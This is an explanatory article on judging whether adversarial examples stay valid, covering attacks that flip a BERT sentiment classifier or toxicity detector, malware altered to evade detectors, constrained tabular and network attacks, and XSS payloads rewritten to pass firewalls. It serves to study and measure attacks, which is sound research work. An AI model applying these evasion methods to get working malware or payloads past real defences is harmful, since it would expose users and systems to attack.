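# Checking whether adversarial examples in text and security are valid

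## What makes an adversarial example valid

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong after getting the original right. Some of the earliest cases involved spam filters, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates those to 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure how easily a model fails, and add them to training data so that it fails less often. Both uses assume that the altered input is still what the original was, such as a hostile review. If the change makes the review friendly, a model that labels it friendly is correct, and counting that as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is. An altered input is valid when it keeps what the study requires, whether that is its label, its meaning or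 its function.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using BERT, a language model, trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched the classification to positive, although any reader would call both versions negative. In security, the attack in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) changed only filler bytes at the end of a malicious program's file and left its instructions alone. The program still worked as before, but MalConv, a neural network that classifies files from their raw bytes, could now classify it as harmless.

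### Why "too small to see" does not carry over

For images, the usual standard is that a human should not notice the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces this standard to an early, surprising result in which a tiny change to a photograph's pixels changed a model's answer but left the photograph looking the same. Later papers let the attacker add any change δ whose size ‖δ‖ stays within a limit ε, where ‖δ‖ summarizes all the pixel changes in one number. Even for images, this number is only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but gives a large ‖δ‖.

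Text cannot be altered invisibly the way an image can. Anyone who sees "film" and "films" side by side can spot the difference, and Tonni, Faustini and Dras make this point about altered text generally in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. Even a small edit can change the meaning, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence.

Program files pose a different problem because nobody looks at their bytes. An attacker can recolour every pixel of a picture and still have a picture, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out, whereas one wrong byte can crash a program or change what it does. *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (2019) displays malicious files as grey-scale pictures, a common way to classify them. A faint change to such a picture may fool the classifier,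 but it does not ensure that the file still runs with the same logic. Even large changes can preserve a program's function. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes attacks that insert arbitrary content where it does not affect what the program does.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need their changes to be imperceptible, and found no compelling example. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Malware authors need their malware to work, but have no reason to keep their changes small.

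### Success in two parts

If size is the wrong test, something has to replace it. Morris and colleagues define success in two parts. Let F be the model, x an input that F classifies correctly, and x′ the altered version. The attack succeeds if

- the goal G(F, x′) holds, meaning that the model is fooled, and
- every constraint C(x, x′) holds.

The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test that compares the altered input with the original. *Phantomware* (2026) states the same definition for malware, where the attacker searches for a variant that keeps the original's function and that the detector misclassifies. Such a variant may not exist. If the detector correctly flags every working version of a file, no attack can evade detection without breaking the file.

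The two parts are connected. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, describe a mistake as a difference between the model's output and that of an oracle, an ideal judge who knows the right answer. Researchers seldom have such a judge for the altered input x′, so they assume that its right answer is the same as for the original x and test only whether the model's answer has changed. When the assumption fails, the "error" may be a correct answer. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) give an example in *TaeBench*, a collection of altered abusive comments. One original comment called some Facebook users idiots who post examples of their stupidity. An attack changed it to describe organisations posting examples of their achievements, and a detector that had flagged the original correctly passed the new version.

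(In the rest of the literature, and from here on, "oracle" has a humbler sense: any procedure that decides whether an altered input is valid, be it a test run, a set of rules, a person or another model.)

For text, Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds. To illustrate each kind, they change the first line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", in a way that violates that constraint.

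| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Heavy misspelling throughout |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look tampered with | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

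Overlap is the easiest to measure. The common measure is edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. It is also the measure most similar to the standard used for images, and it has the same weakness, since a small edit can change the meaning. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's", for example, changes only a few characters but refers to a different season.

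Not every study needs all four. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar. Non-suspicion doesn't matter for an illegally copied PDF, because its readers know that someone has doctored it and do not care. It matters a great deal for a phishing email, which has to get past a filter and then convince a person. Tonni and colleagues add that suspicion comes in degrees. A review with one letter missing from its first word looks like a typing slip, while the same review with "childish comedies" in place of "teen comedies", and several other odd synonyms, looks machine-written. Of the four kinds, only semantics bears directly on validity, since an insult is still an insult when it is ungrammatical or suspicious.

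### Label, meaning and function

Validity itself comes in three forms, and papers do not always make clear which one they tested.

Label preservation means that people would still put the altered text in the same class as the original. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warned that an example loses its purpose if the alteration changes the correct answer as well as the model's answer, and that few of the attacks it covered took this into account. Meaning preservation is usually stricter, because it requires the altered text to still say what the original said. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested the two separately in their questionnaire for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. To test the label, they showed people a single text and asked whether it was positive or negative. To test meaning, they showed the original and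 altered texts together and asked people to rate, on a four-step scale, how well the altered text preserved the original's meaning. A positive review altered to praise the photography instead of the acting passes the label test but should fail the meaning test.

A change can also preserve a text's meaning but alter its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels English passages as Modern or Early Modern. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer from Modern to Early Modern. A study that checked only for meaning would count the classifier's new answer as an error. Such tasks are probably rare, but borderline texts are a more common problem. Henderson and colleagues note that a slight change to a sentence lying between two sentiments can properly shift it from one to the other, and that in an earlier survey people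 sometimes changed their answers when they saw the altered text.

The counterpart for software is function preservation, which means that the altered program or attack payload still does what the original did. Henderson and colleagues treat malware as the easy case because disguising a malicious file cannot make it harmless, but this holds only if the file still works. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), most attacks up to then failed to preserve function, and researchers had few ways to check afterwards. *DroidBreaker* (2026) notes that much earlier work on Android apps checked only that an altered app could be repackaged or installed. This is a smoke test, a shallow check that a program can be built, installed or started. Repackaging or installing an app does not show that it does anything when opened.

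Researchers also choose how much of the original's function an adversarial example must preserve. Gilmer and colleagues require only that malware still deliver its harmful payload, whatever else changes. A study that requires all of the program's behaviour to stay the same imposes a requirement that real attackers don't face, so it may reject files that would do damage. Similarly, in text, a spammer who wants any advertisement to get through has more freedom than one with a particular message to deliver.

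### Feature space and problem space

All three forms of validity are properties of real objects, such as sentences, files and web requests, but models work on numbers that represent those objects. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this difference. The problem space Z contains the objects. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a list of numbers, φ(z) = x, and these lists make up the feature space X. For a program, the numbers might record which system functions it calls.

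In feature space, an attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. This is comparatively easy because it only involves calculating with numbers. But for an adversarial example in the problem space, the attacker needs an actual object z′ whose features φ(z′) are equal or close to x + δ, and φ usually can't be inverted. Many different programs can have the same feature values, and some feature values match no program. Image attacks mostly avoid this problem because the attacker can trace the effect of each pixel through the model and adjust the pixels directly.

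Researchers sometimes add limits in feature space to make the result more realistic, for instance by allowing the numbers to show new function calls but never the removal of old ones. These limits rule out some impossible cases, but they cannot establish that a working program exists, or that it does what the original did, because a list of numbers cannot be run. NIST cites two studies of network security in which methods borrowed from image-like data produced infeasible examples for this reason. A success rate computed only in feature space therefore measures how the model responds to certain numbers, not whether anyone could send it an input that produces them.

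### Where a check can act

Validity can be checked at three points, the first of which is the choice of permitted changes. For example, if a program never uses the filler bytes in the malicious file, changing them should not affect what it does. Pierazzi and colleagues mention that an attack may preserve semantics "by construction" in this way, although their own formal definition relies on a suite of tests, since no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. In text, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a similar stage, in which limits apply before any change is made. Checking at this point takes the least effort, but validity then depends on whether the permitted changes are as safe as their designers believe.

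The second point at which validity can be checked is during the search. An attack program typically tries many candidates, and it can compute a similarity score or run a grammar checker on each one and discard those that fail. The attacks that Morris and colleagues studied apply their constraints this way. Rejecting a candidate does little harm here, because the search can try another version of the same input.

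Last, researchers can check the finished examples. Test runs and panels of human readers mostly belong at this stage because they are too slow or expensive to use on every candidate. The *Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* calls it unrealistic to run every altered file in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing dangerous programs. Rejecting an example this late usually means losing the input altogether, even if another altered version would have passed. Two studies with equally strict checks can therefore report different success rates only because they applied the checks at different stages.

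### What an imperfect check does to the count

Any of these checks can err, and the errors affect the results. In an invented example, an attack produces one altered version of each of 100 inputs, and 90 of these fool the model. The attack success rate, which researchers usually count before any independent check of validity, is 90%. Only 30 of the 90 are truly valid. A check then sorts the 90 as follows.

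| | Truly valid | Truly invalid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check accepts | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Check rejects | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

A false acceptance is an invalid example that passes the check. Here, 12 of the 60 invalid examples pass, a rate of 20%. A false rejection is a valid example that fails the check, and 3 of the 30 valid examples do, a rate of 10%. The valid success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which an altered version both fools the model and passes a stated check. It is 39% with this check and would be 30% with a perfect one.

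Of the 39 examples that pass, 12 (31%) are invalid. This share differs from the false acceptance rate of 20% because it also depends on how many of the attack's examples are valid. If 60 of the 90 examples had been valid and the check's two error rates had stayed the same, 54 valid and 6 invalid examples would pass, so 10% of the accepted set would be invalid. If only 10 had been valid, 9 valid and 16 invalid examples would pass, and 64% would be invalid. A check that worked well on one attack can therefore accept mostly invalid examples from a cruder one.

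If the error rates of the check are known, they can be used to estimate how many examples are valid. If V is the true number of valid examples, the expected number of passes is 0.9V + 0.2(90 − V), and setting this equal to 39 gives V = 30. Anyone who wants to train a model on the 39 passing examples also needs to know which 12 are invalid, and this calculation can't identify them.

Using the check inside the search makes its errors a bigger problem, because the search can test many candidates for the same input. If each invalid candidate has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass 89% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only indicative, but an error rate measured on single examples can badly understate how often a long search ends in an invalid example.

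*TaeBench* checked validity after the comments had been altered. Zhu and colleagues started with 936,742 altered comments, removed duplicates, and filtered for grammar and naturalness, which left 401,782. The final filter used a large language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the 264,672 comments that both judged to be still toxic. Human annotators looked at samples of 200 from each stage and found that 88.5% of the raw comments were toxic, compared with 88.0% just before the final filter and 94.2% after it.

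Those percentages imply that about 104,000 of the roughly 137,000 comments discarded at the last step were valid. The filter therefore rejected about 30% of the valid comments and let through about a third of the invalid ones. These are rough estimates because they rest on samples of 200, but most of the discarded comments were very likely valid. The final set is 94% valid largely because 88% of the comments that reached the filter were already valid.

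## Rules meant to guarantee validity

Because test runs and panels of readers are slow, many researchers look for rules that would make them unnecessary. Some rules allow an attack to make only harmless changes, such as edits to filler bytes that a program never uses. Others allow any change but reject impossible results, such as a record of network traffic that pairs a service with a protocol that cannot carry it. Either kind of rule would guarantee validity if nobody had overlooked a way for an input to break and the software applying the rules had no bugs.

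### The problem-space framework

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker who applies a transformation T, usually a sequence of smaller changes, to an object z and obtains T(z) = z′. They say a guarantee that z′ is valid has to cover four constraints, which the designer of the attack should state in advance.

| Constraint | Symbol | What it covers | Example for software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
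| Available transformations | 𝒯 | The changes an attacker can make automatically | Adding code but never removing it |
| Preserved semantics | Υ | Tests on which z and z′ must give the same result | Both programs produce the same output from the same input |
| Plausibility | Π | Tests, usually by people, that z′ looks genuine | A developer believes that a person wrote the code |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Λ | Routine processing that must leave z′ unchanged | A tool that strips out unused code |

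Together these rules form the set Γ, and an altered object must satisfy all of them. Only Υ directly concerns whether a malicious program is still malicious. Plausibility is close to what Morris and colleagues call non-suspicion.

The filler-byte attack in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* preserves semantics by construction, but a defender could undo it by stripping redundant bytes from files. Researchers who attacked PDF classifiers used a sandbox to confirm that the altered files still produced their malicious network activity. In a text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues also describe, the researchers relied on rules to preserve meaning, allowing only look-alike characters and swaps between similar words. They asked people about the results only to check plausibility.

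### Side-effect features

Changing a real object often changes features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If δ is the change the attacker wanted, the altered object has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

In an invented example, a detector describes each phone app by three yes-or-no features: whether it sends text messages (a), displays a map (b) and asks for the user's location (c). The detector computes 2a − 3b + 2c and flags the app as malicious if the result is above zero.

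| | a | b | c | Score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original app, x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Malicious |
| What the attacker wants, x + δ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Harmless |
| What the attacker gets, x + δ + η | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Malicious |

Suppose the map code only works in an app that asks for the user's location. Adding the map alone would fool the detector, but the real app then has all three features, so the detector flags it. If the detector instead treated location requests as evidence that an app is harmless, this side effect would help the attacker. The same code can also have different side effects in different apps, so an attacker generally has to build the app to find out what they are.

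### From feature space to real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when an attack on numerical features can be turned into an attack on real objects. Let Ω be the rules on how features may change, and let f be a score that is below zero exactly when the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

A necessary condition for a working altered object to exist is that some δ permitted by Ω makes f(x + δ) negative, because the difference between the object's features and x is such a δ. The proof assumes that Ω permits every feature change that a real object could produce. If a rule is too strict, a search that obeys it can find nothing even though a real attack exists.

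The sufficient condition adds a second requirement. For every δ that Ω permits, there must be a known transformation that satisfies Γ and produces exactly x + δ, so the attacker can set any feature to any permitted value without side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition, but the phone app does not, because nobody can switch on the map without changing other features. When the condition fails, as it probably does for most software, an attack may still exist, but success in feature space does not show whether one does.

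Adding the dependency to Ω can narrow the gap. If Ω required any app with a map to also request the location, the search would have excluded the impossible app.

### Relations between features

Most work on such rules concerns network traffic and tabular data, meaning records with named columns, such as loan applications. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 33 kept some features fixed, such as date of birth, and 38 restricted features to permitted values, so that an age stays a whole number in a sensible range. Only 28 dealt with relations between features. Among those, 19 enforced the relations explicitly, and most of the others relied on a generative model to imitate the relations in real data. That approach seems unreliable, since in one test up to 99% of the records such models generated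 broke the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) used a stricter count and credited only one earlier piece of work with supporting relations between features.

A typical relation is that a total must equal the sum of its parts. Suppose a borrower has a mortgage of 80,000 euros and card debt of 5,000, so the record gives a total debt of 85,000. An attack that treats each column separately might lower the total to 60,000 and leave the parts unchanged. The check computes |total − (mortgage + card debt)|, which has risen from 0 to 25,000, and rejects the record.

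*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small language for rules like this. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. A record passes when its penalties add up to zero. For loan requests, one rule is the formula linking the monthly instalment to the amount, interest rate and term. For network traffic, one rule caps packet size at 1,500 bytes.

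They then counted separately how often each method found a record that obeyed the rules, one that fooled the model, and one that did both. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the original records.

| Model and data | Method | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | Standard attack | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | Standard attack, then repair | 100 | 0 | 0 |
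| Neural network, botnet traffic | Search that takes account of the rules | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neural network, loan requests | Standard attack | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Neural network, loan requests | Search that takes account of the rules | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Random forest, malware | Search that takes account of the rules | 100 | 100 | 39.3 |

On botnet traffic, the standard attack fooled the network every time but never produced a possible record. A solver, a program that looks for nearby values satisfying all the rules, repaired every record, but none of the repaired records fooled the network. In the malware row, the search found a version that both obeyed the rules and fooled the model for only 39.3% of malicious records. The row is easy to misread because the search met each condition separately for every record.

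A record can obey every relation and still be invalid. If the attack lowers the card debt along with the total, the record is consistent again but describes a borrower with less debt, and approving that loan may be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", a single permitted edit that gives a lender good reason to refuse. Only 6 of the 53 studies they reviewed considered whether altered records kept their meaning or class. Kireev and colleagues, one of the teams reviewed, argue that this requirement is unsuitable for tabular data. They consider the threat real if the attacker reaches their goal with a feasible record, even if its correct label has changed. That criterion seems reasonable for estimating a bank's losses, but meeting it does not show that the model made a mistake.

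### How good the rules are

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) calls a set of rules sound if everything it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts everything that is possible. Incomplete rules cause false rejections. Unsound rules cause false acceptances, so a guarantee of validity needs soundness above all. The terms are confusing, because a list with a rule missing is incomplete in everyday English but unsound in this sense.

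Often, experts write the rules by hand. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, did this for NSL-KDD, a widely used set of network traffic records whose data go back to 1999. Their filter for TCP, one of the main internet protocols, takes each altered record through these steps:

1. Convert the yes-or-no features to whole numbers, and make sure each is 0 or 1.
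2. If the record is marked as TCP, make sure that it is not also marked as another protocol.
3. Look for at least one service that TCP can carry.
4. Look for at least one connection flag that TCP allows.
5. Keep the record if it passes.

The validity check rejected up to 80.3% of the examples, depending on the attack. The paper says that exactly one category of each kind may be switched on, but the filter as printed checks only for at least one permitted service, so a record with two services would pass. It also doesn't compare the number of bytes with the number of packets, although the paper stresses numerical relations. Some of the accepted records may therefore be impossible too, which would make the true share of invalid examples higher.

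Sheatsley and colleagues instead had a program learn the rules from data. The program starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose the data contain four combinations: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The remaining rules reject SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, as they should. But if DNS over TCP were missing from the data, the rules might reject it too, even though it is possible.

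The method guarantees soundness only when its rules accept the training records and nothing else. Such rules are useless for judging new inputs, so the team used the most permissive rules the method can learn, which also give the attacker the most freedom. Even so, up to 82% of one standard attack's examples broke them. The team also learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to the test data, where they rejected 1.7% of the real network records and 0.45% of the real website records. These false rejection rates are low, but they don't measure soundness, and they cover only ordinary records. Altered records are unusual by design, so the rules could reject valid ones more often.

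In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) argue that these learned rules are unsound, because examples that satisfy them often could not exist as real objects. Their system learns more expressive rules, each listing conditions that cannot hold together. For instance, a web page cannot have 100% empty links and also 20% links to other sites. The system tolerates a few violations in the training data, because real datasets contain malformed records. In a phishing test, examples that satisfied these rules were easier to turn into real pages than examples from earlier methods, though satisfying the rules does not guarantee that a real page can be built.

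The two teams also disagree about whether such rules protect a model. Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%, although they counted every example they could not repair as a correct classification. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of learned rules with a different attack. Of its examples, 87.6% both fooled the model and satisfied the rules, compared with at most 60% in earlier work. The protection seems to have come partly from the weakness of the earlier attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had already reported that network data left surprising room for attacks even when it had to obey the internet's basic protocols.

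*SoK* (2023), a review of intrusion detection, distinguishes traffic that a real network could carry from traffic that also does what the attacker intended. Rules about protocols and services address only whether a network could carry the traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to cover the attacker's purpose as well by keeping each feature within the range seen for that type of attack, so that a flood of traffic keeps a packet rate typical of recorded floods. However, a flood record can stay within range on every feature and still combine values in a way that would not overload anything. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that confirming malicious behaviour would mean replaying the traffic, which may be impossible when a dataset leaves out the original packets. Rules of this kind are still used, for example in *NetDiffuser* (2026), which enforces domain-specific constraints on the network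 examples it generates.

### Reverting forbidden changes

Rules can also repair an example instead of rejecting it. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) represent each program as a list of zeros and ones that record whether it has certain features, such as a permission or a call to a system function. They decided which changes to permit for each dataset based on industry documentation, earlier research and how the dataset encodes its features. After an attack alters a list, they round its values to 0 or 1 and restore every feature the attack was not allowed to change.

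Then they test the model again, because the changes they undid may be the ones that fooled it. For example, if the rules forbade adding a map to the phone app, removing the map would bring the score back to 2 and the app would count as malicious again. An example that still works must also fool at least three of four stand-in models before they try it on the real target.

The best attack of this type by Rashid and Such reached a peak evasion rate of 42.3% on the Windows dataset, where the rules allowed only additions. It reached about 96% on two Android datasets, where the rules also allowed some removals. Rashid and Such attribute the difference to the tighter restrictions on Windows, although the datasets differ in other ways. These rates are also higher than a valid success rate would be, because they exclude examples that had already failed against the stand-in models.

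Rashid and Such call their procedure a "lower bound" on preserved function within feature space. They stayed in feature space and built no altered programs, so the procedure is better understood as a minimum precaution than as a measured minimum share of programs that still worked.

### Grammar checkers and synonym lists

For text, one such rule can use a grammar checker to discard any altered version with more errors than the original. The rule compares error counts because many real reviews and comments already contain errors. This check reduces the number of examples an attack finds, but it doesn't test whether the meaning has changed. For example, replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the meaning without adding a grammatical error. In *TaeBench*, the share of altered comments that were still toxic was about the same after the grammar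 and naturalness filters as before them.

An attack that uses a synonym list may replace a word only with one that the list gives as an equivalent, so in theory every replacement preserves the meaning. Some lists come from dictionaries. Others come from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it. The text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues describe used word vectors called GloVe.

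Dictionaries list synonyms for each sense of a word, but a simple replacement rule does not identify which sense the writer meant. "Chilly" can replace "cool" in a weather report, but not in a review that calls a film cool. Word vectors add a different risk, because opposites such as "summer" and "winter" often appear in similar sentences and can end up close together. Small changes in meaning also add up when an attack replaces several words, even if each swap looks acceptable alone.

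### Safe changes and faulty tools

The case for validity by construction is stronger for software, because a programmer can sometimes show that a change has no effect when the program runs. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their attack on Android malware detectors this way. It only adds code to a malicious app and places that code behind conditions that are practically never true, so the app should behave as before.

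Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but only among the apps that their editing tool processed without errors. Those made up 73.3% to 89.5% of the apps, depending on the detector and how confidently the attack had to fool it, so counting every attempted app would lower the success rate to that range. They attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, not to a flaw in the idea, and they may well be right. These errors were easy to notice because the tool stopped with an error message. A bug that damaged an app without causing an error message would be worse, because the app would still count as valid under the argument from construction.

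Perhaps for this reason, they supplemented the argument by installing and starting each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They called this a smoke test because they could not explore every path through the app. They also point to an earlier Android attack that moved code around in a broadly similar way and broke most of the apps it altered. In test runs from 2026, some files also stopped working after supposedly safe changes.

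### A well-formed file may not work

Checks of file structure test the finished file instead of the change made to it. For a Windows program, a checker can confirm that the header is readable, that the sections are where the section table puts them, and that the list of imported system functions makes sense. These checks are quick and catch files that Windows would refuse to load, but they do not establish what a program does once it has loaded.

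In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) propose a defence for malware detectors and test it against attacks that, they write, keep the malware working. They present results from structural checks as evidence of this. Their results, in percent, are as follows.

| Check | Pass rate | Attack success rate | "Func. Preserved" | "Overall Success" |
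| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File structure | 94.2 | 28.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Section integrity | 91.8 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Import table | 96.1 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Entropy bounds | 87.3 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 24.4 |
| Combined | 92.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 |

None of the four checks tests whether a program works. Entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, is an especially poor indicator of this, since compressed programs look random and run normally.

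In each row, the "Func. Preserved" figure equals the pass rate multiplied by the attack success rate, apart from rounding, so this column does not come from a separate test either. For file structure, 94.2% of 28.7% is 27.0%. Multiplying by the pass rate a second time gives the "Overall Success" column, so the final figures appear to subtract the same failures twice.

The "Combined" row is the average of the four rows above it. It can't be the share of files that passed all four checks, because that share can't be higher than the lowest pass rate, 87.3%. If the checks covered the same files and no file failed more than one, only 69.4% passed all four.

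Chaudhary and Doppalpudi do not report running any file, before or after alteration. Their dataset represents each program as a list of 2,381 numbers, and they measured the speed of their defence on lists extracted in advance. They do not explain how they checked an import table for an altered list of numbers, or whether they rebuilt any files from those lists. At most, the pass rates of 87% to 96% show that the files were well formed, and a file can pass all of these checks and still crash on its first instruction.

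## Testing whether altered web attack payloads still work

Running an altered attack is the most direct way to find out whether it still works. This suits web attacks because the payload is a short piece of text that researchers can send to a test website. Most research covers two kinds of attack.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include the attacker's code in one of its pages. When someone opens the page, their browser runs the code, which can steal data or act in their name.

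In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for ordinary input, such as a user number. If the website pastes this input into its own command, the database may return or change records that the attacker should not be able to reach.

Many websites use a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and tries to block attack payloads using written rules, a machine-learning model or both. An adversarial example here is a payload rewritten so that the firewall lets it through. To test whether the rewritten payload still works, researchers insert it into a page or database whose weaknesses and contents they know, then compare the result with a reference, such as the same page without the payload or the effect of the original payload.

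### Comparing page structure

Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025) built such an oracle in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* to re-examine an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2022. The attack program chose from 27 kinds of alteration and learned by trial and error which sequences got a payload past a detector. It earned 10 points when a payload escaped and lost 1 point when the detector caught it, whether or not the payload still worked. Chen and colleagues reported that between 92% and almost 100% of payloads escaped, depending on the detector, but they did not check whether those payloads still worked as attacks.

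The oracle works as follows:

1. A web server inserts the payload into a template page.
2. A parser turns the page into a tree of its elements, such as headings, links and scripts.
3. A second program compares this tree with the tree of the template alone.
4. If the trees differ in any way, the oracle classifies the payload as an attack.

A payload that adds a script changes the page's structure, while a name or a search term adds only text. The oracle classifies an input as an attack if it changes the structure. The ruin rate is the share of supposedly malicious payloads that the oracle does not classify as attacks. If 93 of 100 altered payloads still change the structure, the ruin rate is 7%.

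Chen and colleagues' code and data were unavailable, so Pasini and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a public dataset. They used the oracle to filter out wrongly labelled payloads, so the ruin rate before alteration was 0%. They then trained three neural network detectors, each about 99.8% accurate on ordinary payloads, and trained ten attack programs against each one. The table gives the average results in percent. Both ruin rates refer to the payloads that escaped.

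| Detector | Escaped | Ruined as sent | Ruined after preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP (a simple network) | 99.73 | 7.07 | 97.84 |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 98.62 | 6.34 | 97.31 |
| CNN (a network for local patterns) | 98.25 | 6.36 | 92.57 |

The last column is so high because of how the detectors prepare their input. They decode the payload, convert it to lower case and split it into tokens, which are short units such as a tag or a function name. They keep only the most common tenth of the tokens and replace the rest with the word "None". This step replaced about 6% of the tokens in unaltered payloads, but 44% to 47% of those in the altered payloads that escaped detection. What remained rarely changed the structure of the test page.

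### What each ruin rate measures

A detector preprocesses its own copy of a request, so if it lets the request through, the website and the visitor's browser receive the payload as the attacker sent it. The ruin rate for payloads as sent therefore indicates what share of the attacks that evaded the detector had stopped working. The rate after preprocessing indicates how often the detector's copy no longer contained a recognisable attack.

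The valid success rate depends heavily on which of the two rates is used. With the rate for payloads as sent, about 92% to 93% of all attempts both escaped detection and passed the oracle (for the LSTM, 98.62% × 0.9366 = 92.4%). With the rate after preprocessing, this would fall to between 2% and 7%, but that rate is wrong to use here because it counts attacks as broken when only the detector's copy was broken. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that an attack still succeeds if it escapes because of disruptive preprocessing.

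They object to the original escape rates for a different reason. An attack can defeat these detectors by filling a payload with tokens the detectors do not know, so a high escape rate is weak evidence about whether the networks could recognise a disguised attack. A defender who knew of the weakness could reject requests with too many unknown tokens. An earlier test of theirs supports this explanation. When they built the list of known tokens from one dataset and preprocessed payloads from another, the ruin rate was above 60% before any attack program had altered the payloads.

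### Adding the oracle to the reward

To see whether the attack depended on this weakness, Pasini and colleagues added the oracle to the program's scoring. A payload now lost 2 points whenever its preprocessed form no longer counted as an attack, even if it escaped detection. Such an escape had previously earned 10 points, but now scored lower than being caught.

The escape rate fell only slightly, to between 96.9% and 98.1%. The ruin rate after preprocessing dropped to at most 0.11%, and the share of unknown tokens dropped to about 2%. The detectors were therefore easy to fool even when the preprocessed payload still had the structure of an attack. This result is stronger than the original, and the researchers could only obtain it by checking the preprocessed form.

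The 0.11% figure is weaker evidence that the payloads worked, because the same oracle trained the attack programs and graded them. A program could have learned to produce payloads that the oracle wrongly accepts, and the final ruin rate would not show it. Pasini and colleagues also report the ruin rate in this experiment only for the preprocessed form. The rate for payloads as sent was probably low too, but decoding and lower-casing can change whether a payload works. The valid success rate with the penalty is therefore unknown.

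### Whether a browser ran the script

Pasini and colleagues write that their oracle mimics executing a payload. They list a web server, a tool for filling in templates, the BeautifulSoup parser and a library for comparing trees. None of these runs JavaScript, the language of most payload scripts, and they name no browser, so they give no evidence that any of the altered scripts ran. The oracle established only that a payload changed a page's structure, which is usually necessary for an attack but not sufficient.

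Some invented cases show how the two can come apart.

| What the altered payload puts in the page | Oracle's decision | Does the attack work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new script with a typing error in its code | Accept, because the structure changed | No |
| Bold text and nothing else | Accept, because the structure changed | No |
| Code inside a script that the page already had | Possibly reject, because there is no new element | Yes |

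The first two cases would make the true ruin rate higher than the measured 6% to 7%, so the valid success rate of about 92% may be too high. The third would make the success rate too low. The study cannot show how often the oracle rejects working attacks, because the initial filtering had already removed any that the oracle did not recognise. Pasini and colleagues say that the oracle may misclassify payloads and that a different design could produce different ruin rates.

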